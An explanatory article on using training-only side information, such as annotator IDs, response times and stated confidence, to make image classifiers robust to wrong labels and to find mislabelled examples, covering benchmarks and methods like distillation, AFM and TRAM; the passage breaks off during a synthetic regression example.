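# Using information available only during training to find mislabelled data

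## Wrong labels and information that exists only during training

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples labelled by people or other models. In large datasets, some of those labels are wrong, which is known as label noise. Many datasets also record how each label was produced, such as who gave it, how long that person took, or how sure a labelling model was. This information is available during training but not when the model is in use, because nobody has labelled the new inputs. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at Google and at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, used this information to make models less sensitive to wrong labels and to find those labels.

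Suppose a dataset holds 50,000 photographs in ten classes and stores the annotator's ID next to each label. One careless annotator labels 5,000 of the photographs by picking a class at random, and everyone else labels correctly. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of this case as a thought experiment. The paper also reports an experiment on a relabelled copy of ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), in which one labeller chose classes at random for about 10% of the images.

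The label in the dataset is the observed label, ỹ. The clean label, y, is the one that a benchmark treats as correct, and the noise rate is the share of observed labels that differ from the clean ones. A random pick among ten classes is right one time in ten, so about 4,500 of the careless annotator's 5,000 labels are wrong, and the noise rate of the whole set is 9%. Each training example is a triplet (x, ỹ, a) of the input x (the photograph), the observed label ỹ and the side information a (the ID). The ID narrows the search for wrong labels from 50,000 examples to 5,000, but it can't identify the 500 or so of those that are correct. At test time the model gets only x.

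### Why networks usually learn the mistakes last

Deep networks can fit a training set in which every label is random, but they tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) found this order by comparing training on real data with training on noise, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). In the case above, thousands of correctly labelled dogs push the network's weights in roughly the same direction at every step. A ship labelled "dog" pushes them in a direction that few other examples share, so it has little effect early in training.

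*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives this order mathematically for a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has one part that depends on the label and one part that does not. The network first fits all the correctly labelled examples through the label-dependent part and does not fit the mislabelled ones. As the loss on the correctly labelled examples shrinks, the gradient along the label-independent part becomes the larger of the two, and the network starts to fit the wrong labels through that part.

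That second stage lowers accuracy on new photographs. Nothing in a photograph of a ship predicts the label "dog", so the network can fit the label only by recognising that particular photograph. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) points out that the image then serves only as an example ID. Layers that should represent what dogs look like learn to tell individual photographs apart instead.

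Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measure memorisation in this sense in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They count how many wrongly labelled training examples the network predicts with the observed label and how many with the clean one. They also compute how much the predictions reveal about the observed label once the clean label is known. Over 89 training runs on MNIST, this quantity rose on the training set as the network memorised. It stayed near zero on held-out images whose wrong labels they drew afterwards by the same rule, so what the network learned from the wrong labels did not carry over to new images. However, their noise was synthetic and did not depend on how an image differed from others in its class. People confuse a cat with a dog more readily than with a truck, and a network can learn some of that pattern.

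Early stopping exploits the order. After each epoch (one pass over the training set) the researcher measures accuracy on a held-out validation set, and at the end keeps the model from the best epoch instead of the last one. The validation labels can be noisy too, because a memorised mistake does not help to predict the label of a different example. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on several relabelled image sets, holding out between 1% and 4% of the noisy training data. For a network that used no side information:

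- on CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from crowd workers, test accuracy was 55.0% with early stopping and 42.6% without;
- on CIFAR-10N, another crowd-labelled version, it was 80.6% against 67.7%;
- on CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, it was 60.4% against 55.8%;
- on the noisier version of ImageNet-PI, whose labels come from other neural networks, it was 47.7% either way.

Training curves in *Pi-DUAL* (Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) suggest why ImageNet-PI is the exception. It has over a million images and 1,000 classes, which makes the noise so hard to fit that an ordinary network still has not fitted most of the wrong labels when training ends, so early stopping has little to prevent. Clean validation labels would not have helped much on the crowd-labelled sets either, since the same network's accuracy changed by less than two points when Ortiz-Jimenez and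 colleagues switched to them. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes a method, Label Wave, that needs no held-out data and picks the stopping point from the overall course of training.

Networks usually fit correct labels first, and their test accuracy falls as they begin to fit the wrong ones, but there are exceptions. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were automobiles with random labels. Smaller and shallower networks got worse late in training, but the larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted every random label. The same happened when the randomly labelled images were cats and dogs instead of automobiles. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports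 that some networks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. This happened on arithmetic tasks and on MNIST under full-batch training, where every update uses the whole training set. The suggested cause is that each wrongly labelled example can then influence the update more than a correctly labelled one. Whether the usual pattern holds therefore depends on the network and how it is trained. It held on CIFAR-10H, where Wang and colleagues saw an ordinary network's test accuracy start to fall just as its accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples began to rise.

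Even where early stopping works, it recovers only part of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. The network that reached 55.0% on CIFAR-10H reaches 88.4% when it trains on clean labels. Stopping also applies to all examples alike, so the network misses whatever it would still have learned from difficult photographs with correct labels. Early stopping makes no use of the annotator ID.

### Privileged information

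In 2006, Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, introduced the idea of an input that exists only during training, before it was used against label noise. He called it "hidden information" in the afterword to a new edition of one of his books. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) introduced the name still used, "privileged information", and developed versions of the support vector machine, a standard classifier, that could use it.

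The motivation came from teaching. Human students seem to need far fewer examples than machines do, and *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) attributes this to the teacher, who gives explanations and comparisons along with the right answer. One of the paper's examples is predicting the outcome of an operation from what doctors know beforehand. Past patients' records also list complications during surgery, which a model can use in training but won't have when it makes a prediction for a new patient. In another example, a pathologist's written report accompanies each biopsy image. Slides by Gavrilov (2012), *SVM+*, describe an example from the 2009 paper in which an expert wrote poetic descriptions of blurry handwritten fives and eights, and the researchers turned them into 21 numbers, including a score for "aggressiveness".

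Some privileged information, such as a pathologist's report, describes the example itself and draws attention to what matters in the image. An annotator's ID or response time instead describes how the example was labelled, and an ID can account for labelling mistakes that nothing in the image explains. Earlier work had mostly assumed that labels were correct and used privileged information as a guide to which examples are easy or hard. In 2022, Collier and colleagues built their method around using it to account for labelling mistakes.

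It is not obvious that this should work, because the finished model predicts from x alone and cannot use anything it learned to do with a. A network that trains with the annotator's ID might even depend on it and do worse without it. Collier and colleagues raise this question, and their answer in outline is that if the network can use the ID to fit the random labels during training, the part that processes the image does not have to fit them. It takes more work to determine how to arrange this and for which kinds of a it succeeds.

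There are two reasons to use a. One is to train a more accurate model, which researchers score on new inputs with clean labels. The other is to list suspect labels in the training set, for someone to correct or throw out. Every suspect label belongs to a training example, so a is available when making the list. But nobody has marked which labels are wrong, so a model cannot simply learn to predict mistakes from a.

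We can make such a list without side information by using the order in which a model memorises examples. Examples that keep a small loss throughout training probably have correct labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this assumption the small-loss hypothesis and describes it as a cornerstone of many methods for noisy labels.

A model with low test accuracy can still produce a good list of suspected wrong labels. Wang and colleagues scored each label by the trained network's confidence in it and measured the result by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. On the noisier ImageNet-PI, an ordinary network without side information reached only 47.2% test accuracy but had an AUC of 0.941. On CIFAR-10H, the accuracy was higher (51.1%) but the AUC was much lower (0.810).

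### The benchmarks

Testing these ideas requires a dataset with observed labels, clean labels and a record of the labelling, and few public datasets have all three. Wang and colleagues used five, all relabelled versions of standard image collections. In the table, "sample-level" means that the dataset has a separate record for each label, and "aggregated" means that it has only averages over groups of labels.

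| Benchmark | Training images | Noise rate | Annotators | Side information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H "worst" | 10,000 | 64.6% | People | Sample-level: annotator ID, experience, time taken |
| CIFAR-10N "worst" | 50,000 | 40.2% | People | Aggregated: annotator ID, experience |
| CIFAR-100N | 50,000 | 40.2% | People | Aggregated: annotator ID, experience |
| ImageNet-PI, low-noise | 1.28 million | 48.1% | Neural networks | Sample-level: confidence in the label, plus the network's ID, size and accuracy |
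| ImageNet-PI, high-noise | 1.28 million | 83.8% | Neural networks | The same as for low-noise |

CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N have several labels per image, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues keep one for each image. The "uniform" version takes one of the available labels at random. The "worst" version takes a wrong label whenever there is one, which deliberately raises the noise rate from 17.4% to 40.2% for CIFAR-10N and from 4.9% to 64.6% for CIFAR-10H.

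The jump is so large for CIFAR-10H because each image has about 51 labels, from a pool of 2,571 annotators, and a single mistake among the 51 makes the "worst" label wrong. If mistakes were spread randomly across images, about 93% of the images would have at least one. The actual figure is 64.6%, which implies that mistakes are concentrated in the harder images. Choosing the worst label also favours careless annotators, because they supply more of the wrong labels. An ordinary dataset with one or two labels per image would look much more like the "uniform" version.

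The benefit of side information differed between two versions of CIFAR-10H, which affects how widely the results apply. On the "worst" version, the two strongest methods with side information that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested beat the network without it by 9 to 10 points. On the "uniform" version, one beat that network by 0.1 points and the other did 0.7 points worse.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For CIFAR-10H, crowd workers relabelled only the test images, so annotator records exist only for those. Researchers therefore swap the two sets, training on the relabelled test images and measuring accuracy on the original training images with their original labels. The model learns from a fifth of the usual data, which lowers the accuracy it can reach even without label noise. With clean labels, the same network reaches 88.4% on the swapped sets and 93.5%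 on the usual split.

CIFAR-10H results are not all comparable either. Collier and colleagues used every label from the 41 least reliable annotators and from 41 of the others, rather than the "worst" version. This gave them 16,400 labels with a noise rate of about 21%. Even on identical "worst" labels, the baseline without side information scored 55.0% for Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues and 51.1% for Wang and colleagues, a gap about as large as some of the improvements of one method over another.

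## Which signals to record while labels are being collected

A labelling platform can easily log how long each answer took, but nobody can reconstruct those times once the project is over. The people who run the project therefore decide which side information later methods will have. Wang and colleagues say that side information should ideally let one tell whether a label is wrong and what type of mistake the annotator made, but no single signal comes close to that.

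*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the error in a label into three parts, β + ρ + σ. The first, β, is the difficulty of the item, which affects everyone who labels it. The second, ρ, is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as always calling hares rabbits. The third, σ, is situational noise that changes between sessions, for example because the annotator is tired. A signal is useful if it tracks at least one of these parts, but one that tracks several is hard to interpret.

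### Signals about the annotator

A model given annotator IDs can learn that one person picks classes at random or that another mixes up two species. How well it can learn this depends on how many labels each person gave. *QuMAB* (2025) puts the average at about 200 for CIFAR-10H and about 42 for LabelMe, another crowd-labelled image set. If an annotator gets 10% of labels wrong, then even knowing which ones were wrong, we could estimate that rate only with a standard error of about 2 percentage points from 200 labels, or about 5 from 42. The "worst" version of CIFAR-10H keeps only about four labels per person, so a model can learn very little from the ID alone.

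An annotator ID can also make a good annotator look bad. If one person received all the blurry photographs, their labels will contain more mistakes than other people's, and you can't tell from the ID whether the person or the photographs caused them. Assigning items at random prevents this.

Experience covers how long someone has worked on the task, how many items they have labelled and what training they had. Recording it could help find beginners' mistakes, such as misreading the guidelines, and it is available even for an annotator with few labels. But the date someone joined can reflect something other than experience. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) had crowd workers mark paraphrases in news interviews. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks during training and took longer, and the researchers could not explain why.

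Past accuracy is the most direct measure of an annotator's tendency to mislabel, but measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Approval ratings on crowdsourcing platforms are a poor substitute. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who labelled Reddit posts without reading them, although the project required an approval rate of at least 98%. The paper attributes this to many clients not rejecting bad work because they fear reprisals on review sites. The researchers then measured how often each worker agreed with the majority, and replaced the labels of those who agreed less than a quarter of the time. However, this measure penalises an annotator who is right when most others are wrong.

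### Time on the item and position in the session

A very short labelling time suggests that the annotator did not look at the item properly. A long time may mean that the annotator was careful, struggling or interrupted, or that the item was difficult.

There is good evidence that people take longer to label difficult items. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had at least 11 people name the class of each object in four collections of photographs, and timed each answer. Ambiguous objects went to 11 more people. Based on their totals, answers took an average of 1.5 to 1.9 seconds for objects that needed 11 answers, and 2.1 to 2.4 seconds for those that needed 22. They did not test whether slow answers were wrong more often.

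In preference data, where annotators choose the better of two outputs, a short response time can indicate a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so a strong preference leads to a fast choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to data from many anonymous annotators. But *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that response time was only a weak sign of preference strength in a real dataset, even when the researchers compared times only within each annotator. A two-second answer may therefore come from carelessness or from an easy choice.

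Annotators also work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), they compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and the annotators' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the labels of an unusually fast annotator. For *SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark for judging long videos, the researchers looked for workers who were consistently in the fastest 10%, who contradicted near-unanimous answers, or who scored very low on tasks that most others got right. They manually reviewed anyone with several of these warning signs, and excluded 227 workers in all.

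Recording each label's position in the session could help reveal mistakes caused by tiredness. Annotators in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. But annotators can also get faster with practice. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis in which crowd workers judged whether eight statements were true, reports that the average time fell from 299 seconds for the first statement to 180 for the last, and attributes this to learning. A fast answer late in a session is therefore less suspicious than an equally fast one at the start.

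A dataset of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, with a timestamp for every label. Their agreement was measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three annotators also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which may mean that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. All three sped up, but speed did not account for the fall, because times were nearly the same for tweets they agreed on and tweets they didn't.

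Agreement was higher when the three annotators labelled a tweet closer together in time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. However, the average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from that of fatigue. Annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together. The study had no independently checked labels, so it can't show who was wrong when annotators disagreed.

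### Stated confidence, repeated answers and suggestions

An annotator who reports doubt identifies a particular label as risky, which an ID cannot do. For *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators judged whether source texts supported a set of claims. Agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.68 for claims on which nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 for the others. (When a model supplies the labels, the probability it gives to its own label plays the same part.)

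Stated confidence is misleading when labellers are unaware of gaps in their knowledge. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) compared two groups of ten labellers. More confident people were more accurate in one group (a correlation of 0.33) and less accurate in the other (−0.60). With groups this small, the difference was only borderline significant, but a project can't assume that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way for every labeller.

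Showing an annotator the same item twice reveals slips and guesses. If the item has one right answer and the two labels differ, at least one is wrong. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled passages from research papers with hidden repeats. One gave the same label again in 61 of 80 cases and the other in 67 of 80. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. Slight preferences changed more often than strong ones. Preferences are a matter of taste, so a change shows an unstable label more than a mistake. Repeats miss errors that an annotator makes consistently, such as labelling every hare a rabbit.

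Projects should also record any label the interface suggested to annotators. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class for each object and also collected some answers without a proposal for comparison. For kitchen objects, the proposal raised the share of answers that named the proposed class by 16.8 percentage points. There was no such increase for street scenes in the KITTI dataset.

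### How well the signals predict wrong labels

Most of the evidence so far concerns agreement between annotators. Two studies had reference labels and could count actual mistakes.

At Apple, annotators rate search results in five categories from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable". The Metallica song is a perfect result for the query "Master of Puppets", and a Taylor Swift song is an unacceptable one. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, trained a model to predict which ratings were wrong. They had 42,611 ratings by 751 annotators in 23 countries, for searches in music, video and mobile apps. Experts who had helped to develop the guidelines had checked every rating. The model was a set of small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of those before it, and it used four groups of features:

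- the task, such as how popular the query was, whether it was misspelled and how closely the result matched it;
- the annotator's record, such as their error rate over the past 7 to 28 days, time in the job, recent workload and score on the qualification test;
- the session, meaning the position of the task and the seconds since the session began;
- the answer, meaning the rating itself, the time spent and the length of any comment.

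The AUC was 0.75 for music and 0.65 for both video and apps (chance is 0.5). One model for all three applications did about as well as the separate models, but a model trained on one application and tested on another reached only 0.56 to 0.65.

Ranking the music ratings by suspicion saved a lot of checking, even with a moderate AUC. To find 80% of the wrong ratings, auditors would have to check about 5,000 in random order, but only about 3,000 if they started with the most suspicious. The first 100 in that ranking were more than four times as likely to be wrong as the average rating. Peters and colleagues warn that auditors who know the order may become too ready to find fault, so the selected ratings should be shuffled before auditors see them. The error rate is also far higher among the selected ratings than in the whole dataset, so a project still needs a random sample to estimate its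 noise rate.

The music model relied most on the annotator's error rate over the past 28 days, followed by the rating itself and then the time spent. For video, the time since the session began mattered about three times as much as the time spent on the item. The study reports no model without the behavioural features, so it is unclear how much they add to the AUC. The model was also trained on ratings that experts had marked as right or wrong, which most projects lack.

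Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) found similar causes in logs from a professional labelling platform. In *Minority Reports*, they predicted whether a worker would disagree with the eventual majority on an image, before the worker saw it. The main predictors were the ambiguity of the image, differences between workers, and fatigue within a shift. Time spent on the image could not be a predictor, because the worker had not yet answered. In a simulation, cancelling the assignments most likely to produce disagreement removed 35% of the repeated labels and left over 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged.

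The other study with reference labels produced a public dataset, *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024). Twenty student assistants at the University of Kassel gave about 52,800 labels to 10,484 photographs of look-alike animals in 15 classes, such as hares and rabbits or jaguars and leopards. Of these labels, 67% were right. The annotators used sliders to show how likely they thought each possible class was. Each label was stored with these likelihoods, an annotator pseudonym, a duration and a timestamp. Questionnaires covered the annotators' motivation, concentration and interest in wildlife, and included six factual questions about animals. Each person also labelled some images twice.

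Herde and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely two rankings match, between each of these annotator traits and accuracy. Two traits correlated strongly with accuracy: the score on the factual questions and consistency on repeated images. Neither requires clean labels for the dataset itself, so both suit a new project. With only 20 annotators, rank correlations below about 0.45 are uncertain because they could plausibly be due to chance.

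Traits that predict a labeller's accuracy did not necessarily improve training. The researchers added them to a method that already used the ID of the person who gave each label, and tested it on seven subsets of the labels. Test accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.1 percentage points, and every change was smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The questionnaire probably added little to the IDs because the method could already estimate each person's reliability from their hundreds of labels.

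The likelihoods helped more. Herde and colleagues used them as weights in place of equal votes when training a simple baseline. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points on the subset with one label per image, chosen to be wrong where possible. Annotators who chose the wrong animal had often given the right one some likelihood too, which would explain the gain. On the four subsets without this selection, the change ranged from −0.7 to +2.2 points, which is a better guide to what an ordinary project can expect. Annotators were overconfident when they gave very high likelihoods, and some annotators' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

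### Unreliable annotators and wrong labels

Annotators' IDs, experience and past accuracy help identify who is unreliable. Time, position, stated confidence and whether the annotator changed the answer can vary from one label to the next, so they can help identify which labels are wrong.

Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 photographs, and A gets 30 wrong while B gets 10 wrong. If we know only these error rates, every label from A gets the same suspicion score of 0.30. Discarding all of A's labels would lose the 70 correct ones. A rule that flags labels more likely to be wrong than right would flag none of A's labels, because 0.30 is below one half.

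Now suppose we also have the time for each label, and 24 of A's 30 mistakes are among 40 very fast answers.

| Labels | Number | Wrong | Score from ID | Score from ID and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast | 40 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A, slower | 60 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ID alone gives an AUC of 0.66 over all 200 labels (counting ties as half), entirely by separating A's labels from B's. Among A's own labels the AUC is 0.50, which is chance. Adding the time raises the overall AUC to 0.75. Someone who can check 40 labels would find about 12 mistakes by picking from A's labels at random, and 24 by checking the fast ones.

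An annotator's ID gives more specific information about which labels to doubt when it is combined with the observed label. One *dopanim* annotator was an expert on insects but struggled with squirrels, so a squirrel label from that person deserves more suspicion than a hornet label.

### What to store

A new project should keep one row for every label, including repeats and labels that a majority vote later overrules.

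| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Item ID | 04817 | Links the label to its input |
| Observed label | Hare | The label used in training |
| Hashed annotator ID | 9f3c71 | Tells annotators apart |
| Time shown and time submitted | 14:02:11.3 and 14:02:13.1 | Time on the item, gap to other people's labels |
| Session and position | Session 221, item 87 | Fatigue and practice |
| Stated confidence | Hare 70, rabbit 30 | Doubt about this label |
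| Suggested label | Rabbit | Bias towards suggestions |
| Earlier label by the same person | Row 1,962 | Consistency |

A second table, with one row per hashed ID, can hold each annotator's start date, training and quiz score. A third can hold dated expert checks, so that the project can calculate an annotator's past accuracy at each label using only the checks made before it. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a dataset about how research papers document their data, follows part of this layout. It includes every individual rating with a pseudonymous ID, plus a table of each annotator's role, experience and workload.

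Hashed IDs are enough because the methods only need to tell annotators apart. A hash function turns an ID into a string that is always the same for the same person. An ordinary hash of a worker number or email address is weak protection, since anyone with a list of candidates can hash them all and look for matches. Adding a key before hashing prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Random pseudonyms also work. Herde and colleagues deleted the link between pseudonyms and real identities before they released *dopanim*, and their questionnaires asked only about the task. Deleting the link means that a later project can't recognise the same annotators and reuse their record.

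In a small team, colleagues may recognise an annotator from their exact working hours, even under a pseudonym. A public version of the data can replace the clock time with the seconds spent on each label and its position in the session, which keeps most of the value for finding mistakes.

Replacing the rows with averages would lose much more information. In the Setswana project, the kappa over all batches was 0.76, which is excellent by a common convention but hides the fall to 0.60. In the example of A and B, an average time per annotator would merge A's fast and slow answers, and the AUC would drop from 0.75 back to 0.66. Averaging over groups of labels, as in CIFAR-10N, can remove even the remaining signal. If a group contained A and B in equal parts, all 200 labels would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.50.

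## Training with side information and averaging it out

A network that receives the photograph x and the side information a can learn p(ỹ | x, a), the probability of each observed label given both. In the dataset where one careless annotator picked classes at random for 10% of the photographs, a is the annotator's ID. For a photograph of a dog, the network would learn to predict "dog" with near certainty when the ID belongs to a careful annotator, and to give each of the ten classes a probability of 10% when it belongs to the careless one. But the network needs a value of a to make a prediction, and a new photograph comes without an ID.

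One solution that takes little compute is to replace a with a fixed value, such as zeros or its average over the training set. Collier and colleagues tried both on their relabelled ImageNet. Accuracy was 63.5% with zeros and 65.1% with the average, compared with 71.7% for a network that never had side information. They suspect the replacements did poorly because they were unlike the values used in training. For instance, the average of several annotators' IDs doesn't match any annotator's ID.

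Marginalising means averaging the predictions instead of the side information:

p(ỹ | x) = Σₐ p(ỹ | x, a) · p(a | x)

The weight p(a | x) is the chance that photograph x would have come with side information a. For the dog, the average gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and each other class 0.01. Approximate full marginalisation (AFM) computes this average for every new photograph, while Transfer and Marginalize (TRAM) trains part of the network to produce it directly. An older method, distillation, uses a second network and has no explicit averaging step.

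### Distillation

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate the predictions of a teacher network. It began as a way to compress large networks into small ones. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, adapted it to side information in three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the label from the side information.
2. Compute the teacher's class probabilities s for every training example. These are the soft labels. Dividing the teacher's raw outputs by a temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.
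3. Train a student that receives only x, using the loss (1 − λ) ℓ(ỹ, student(x)) + λ ℓ(s, student(x)).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the target label a high probability. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher instead of fitting the observed labels. Only the student makes predictions after training, so prediction takes the same compute as with an ordinary network.

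The original teacher received a without x. That works when a is a pathologist's report, but an annotator's ID carries almost no information about whether a photograph shows a dog, so later versions for noisy labels give the teacher both. If such a teacher has learned that one annotator picks labels at random, its soft labels for that person's photographs spread the probability over all ten classes, and the student is no longer trained to match a confident mistake. The student can still learn wrong labels, either because λ is below 1 and it also trains on the observed labels, or because the teacher has memorised its training set and repeats the wrong labels in its soft labels.

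Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested their method on simulated two-class problems with 50 input features and only 200 training examples. When the side information a was each example's exact distance from the boundary between the classes, and the labels were noisy, distillation raised accuracy from 88% to 95%. When a consisted of the three features that determined the label, accuracy rose from 89% to 97%. When a was a noise-free copy of the input, accuracy rose only from 68% to 70%, a difference within chance. The clean copy barely helped because the student still has to predict from noisy inputs, and the copy contains no information about that noise. Distillation also did not help when a different three features mattered for each example.

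Recent versions for language models often use the same model as teacher and student, and give the teacher extra text such as a worked solution. *DOPD* (2026) reports that students did worse when the teacher had the final answer than when it had no extra text, while hints that outlined the steps helped most. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this work, describes a case where side information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to a relative 17%. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) compares this training with the same training without the extra text, and finds that changing how the student is trained can make the extra text harmful instead of helpful. These studies are not about wrong labels, but they show why a method that uses side information needs to be compared with the same method without it.

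### Approximate full marginalisation

AFM trains a single network on x and a with the ordinary loss. To classify a new photograph, it draws S values of a from the training set, makes one prediction with each, and averages them:

p(ỹ | x) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(ỹ | x, aₛ)

Collier and colleagues set S, the number of values, to 16,400 on CIFAR-10H and 1,000 on ImageNet. Computation and memory use grow in proportion to S, so AFM can't be used in many products that must respond quickly.

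Drawing a from the whole training set also assumes that a is independent of x, so that p(a | x) = p(a). This holds for annotator IDs if the project assigned photographs at random, but not for response times, because people take longer over difficult photographs. For a blurry photograph, AFM would draw many short response times that occur only with easy photographs, and the training data may not include that combination.

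### TRAM

TRAM has one feature extractor, φ, which turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and two output heads that predict the label from those numbers. One head also receives a. Each training step works as follows:

1. The extractor computes φ(x).
2. The head with side information predicts ỹ from φ(x) and a. Its loss updates both that head and the extractor.
3. The head without side information predicts ỹ from φ(x) alone. Its loss updates only that head.

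The total loss is the sum of the two heads' losses. A stop-gradient enforces the restriction in step 3 by passing φ(x) forward unchanged while blocking the gradient that would otherwise update the extractor.

Suppose the careless annotator has labelled a ship "dog". The head that receives the ID can learn to spread its predictions over all classes for this annotator, whatever the photograph shows. The remaining errors follow no pattern in the photographs, so they do not push the extractor in any consistent direction. The other head does not receive the ID, so without the stop-gradient it could lower its loss by making the extractor recognise this particular ship, which is the memorisation that TRAM is meant to prevent.

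The head with side information is no longer needed after training, so a prediction takes the same compute as an ordinary network's. Collier and colleagues also tried training in two stages, first the extractor with the side information *a*, then the second head on fixed features. This reached 72.7% on ImageNet, against 72.5% for the single-stage version.

The head without side information learns the average because of an identity. Let KL(p ‖ q) measure how far a distribution q is from p, with zero meaning that they are equal. For any prediction q that depends only on x, averaging over a given x,

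E[KL(p(ỹ | x, a) ‖ q)] = KL(p(ỹ | x) ‖ q) + E[KL(p(ỹ | x, a) ‖ p(ỹ | x))].

The last term does not depend on q, so the best choice is q = p(ỹ | x). Training on the observed labels with cross-entropy has the same optimum. TRAM does not need AFM's independence assumption, because every training example pairs a photograph with the side information it came with.

This head still trains on every wrong label, but it has limited capacity to memorise them because, in the basic version, it is a single layer on top of features it cannot change. Even so, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that giving its loss a smaller weight could raise accuracy. The smaller weight slows the head's training, so it fits the correct labels but doesn't have time to fit many of the wrong ones.

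### Results on three datasets

Collier and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. In the table, "cost" is the computation needed for one prediction relative to an ordinary network, and the last three columns give test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Networks trained | Cost | CIFAR-10H | Relabelled ImageNet | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side information | 1 | 1 | 67.0 | 71.7 | 97.8 |
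| AFM | 1 | Up to S | 70.3 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| TRAM | 1 | 1 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 98.2 |
| Distillation without side information | 2 | 1 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 97.8 |
| Distillation with side information | 2 | 1 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 97.8 |
| TRAM with distillation | 2 | 1 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 98.2 |

For CIFAR-10H the side information was the annotators' records, and for ImageNet it was the labeller's ID and the probability it gave to its label. TRAM's gains were 3.1 points on CIFAR-10H and 0.8 points on ImageNet, about the same as AFM's, and it needed only a fraction of the computation.

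Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled for seven kinds of toxicity. The side information lists which of 24 attributes, such as "female" or "Christian", each comment mentions. These attributes describe the comment, not how anyone labelled it, so TRAM's gain of 0.4 points is not evidence that the method can account for labelling mistakes. The attributes also follow directly from the text, which violates AFM's independence assumption. Collier and colleagues say this is why AFM did no better than the ordinary network.

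Distillation without side information did as well as TRAM on both image sets, so a gain of that size is possible without knowing anything about the annotators. Adding side information to the teacher changed almost nothing. TRAM with distillation beat distillation alone by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10H and 1.2 on ImageNet, which is better evidence that side information helps.

The differences were larger on the noisier "worst" version of CIFAR-10H. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report 64.9% for TRAM and 64.0% for AFM, against 55.0% without side information. Distillation fell below that baseline, to 45.4% with side information and 47.9% without. This could happen if the teacher models had memorised many wrong labels and passed them on.

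### What remains after averaging

TRAM and AFM both aim at p(ỹ | x), the distribution of observed labels, and this still includes the mistakes. A synthetic experiment by Collier and colleagues shows the consequence. The input x is a number between 0 and 1, and the target is

y = (1 − a) · sin(2πx) + a · v + ε,

where a is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, v is a random number between −1 and 1, and ε is a little extra noise. When a is 1, a careless annotator has in effect replaced the sine with a random value.

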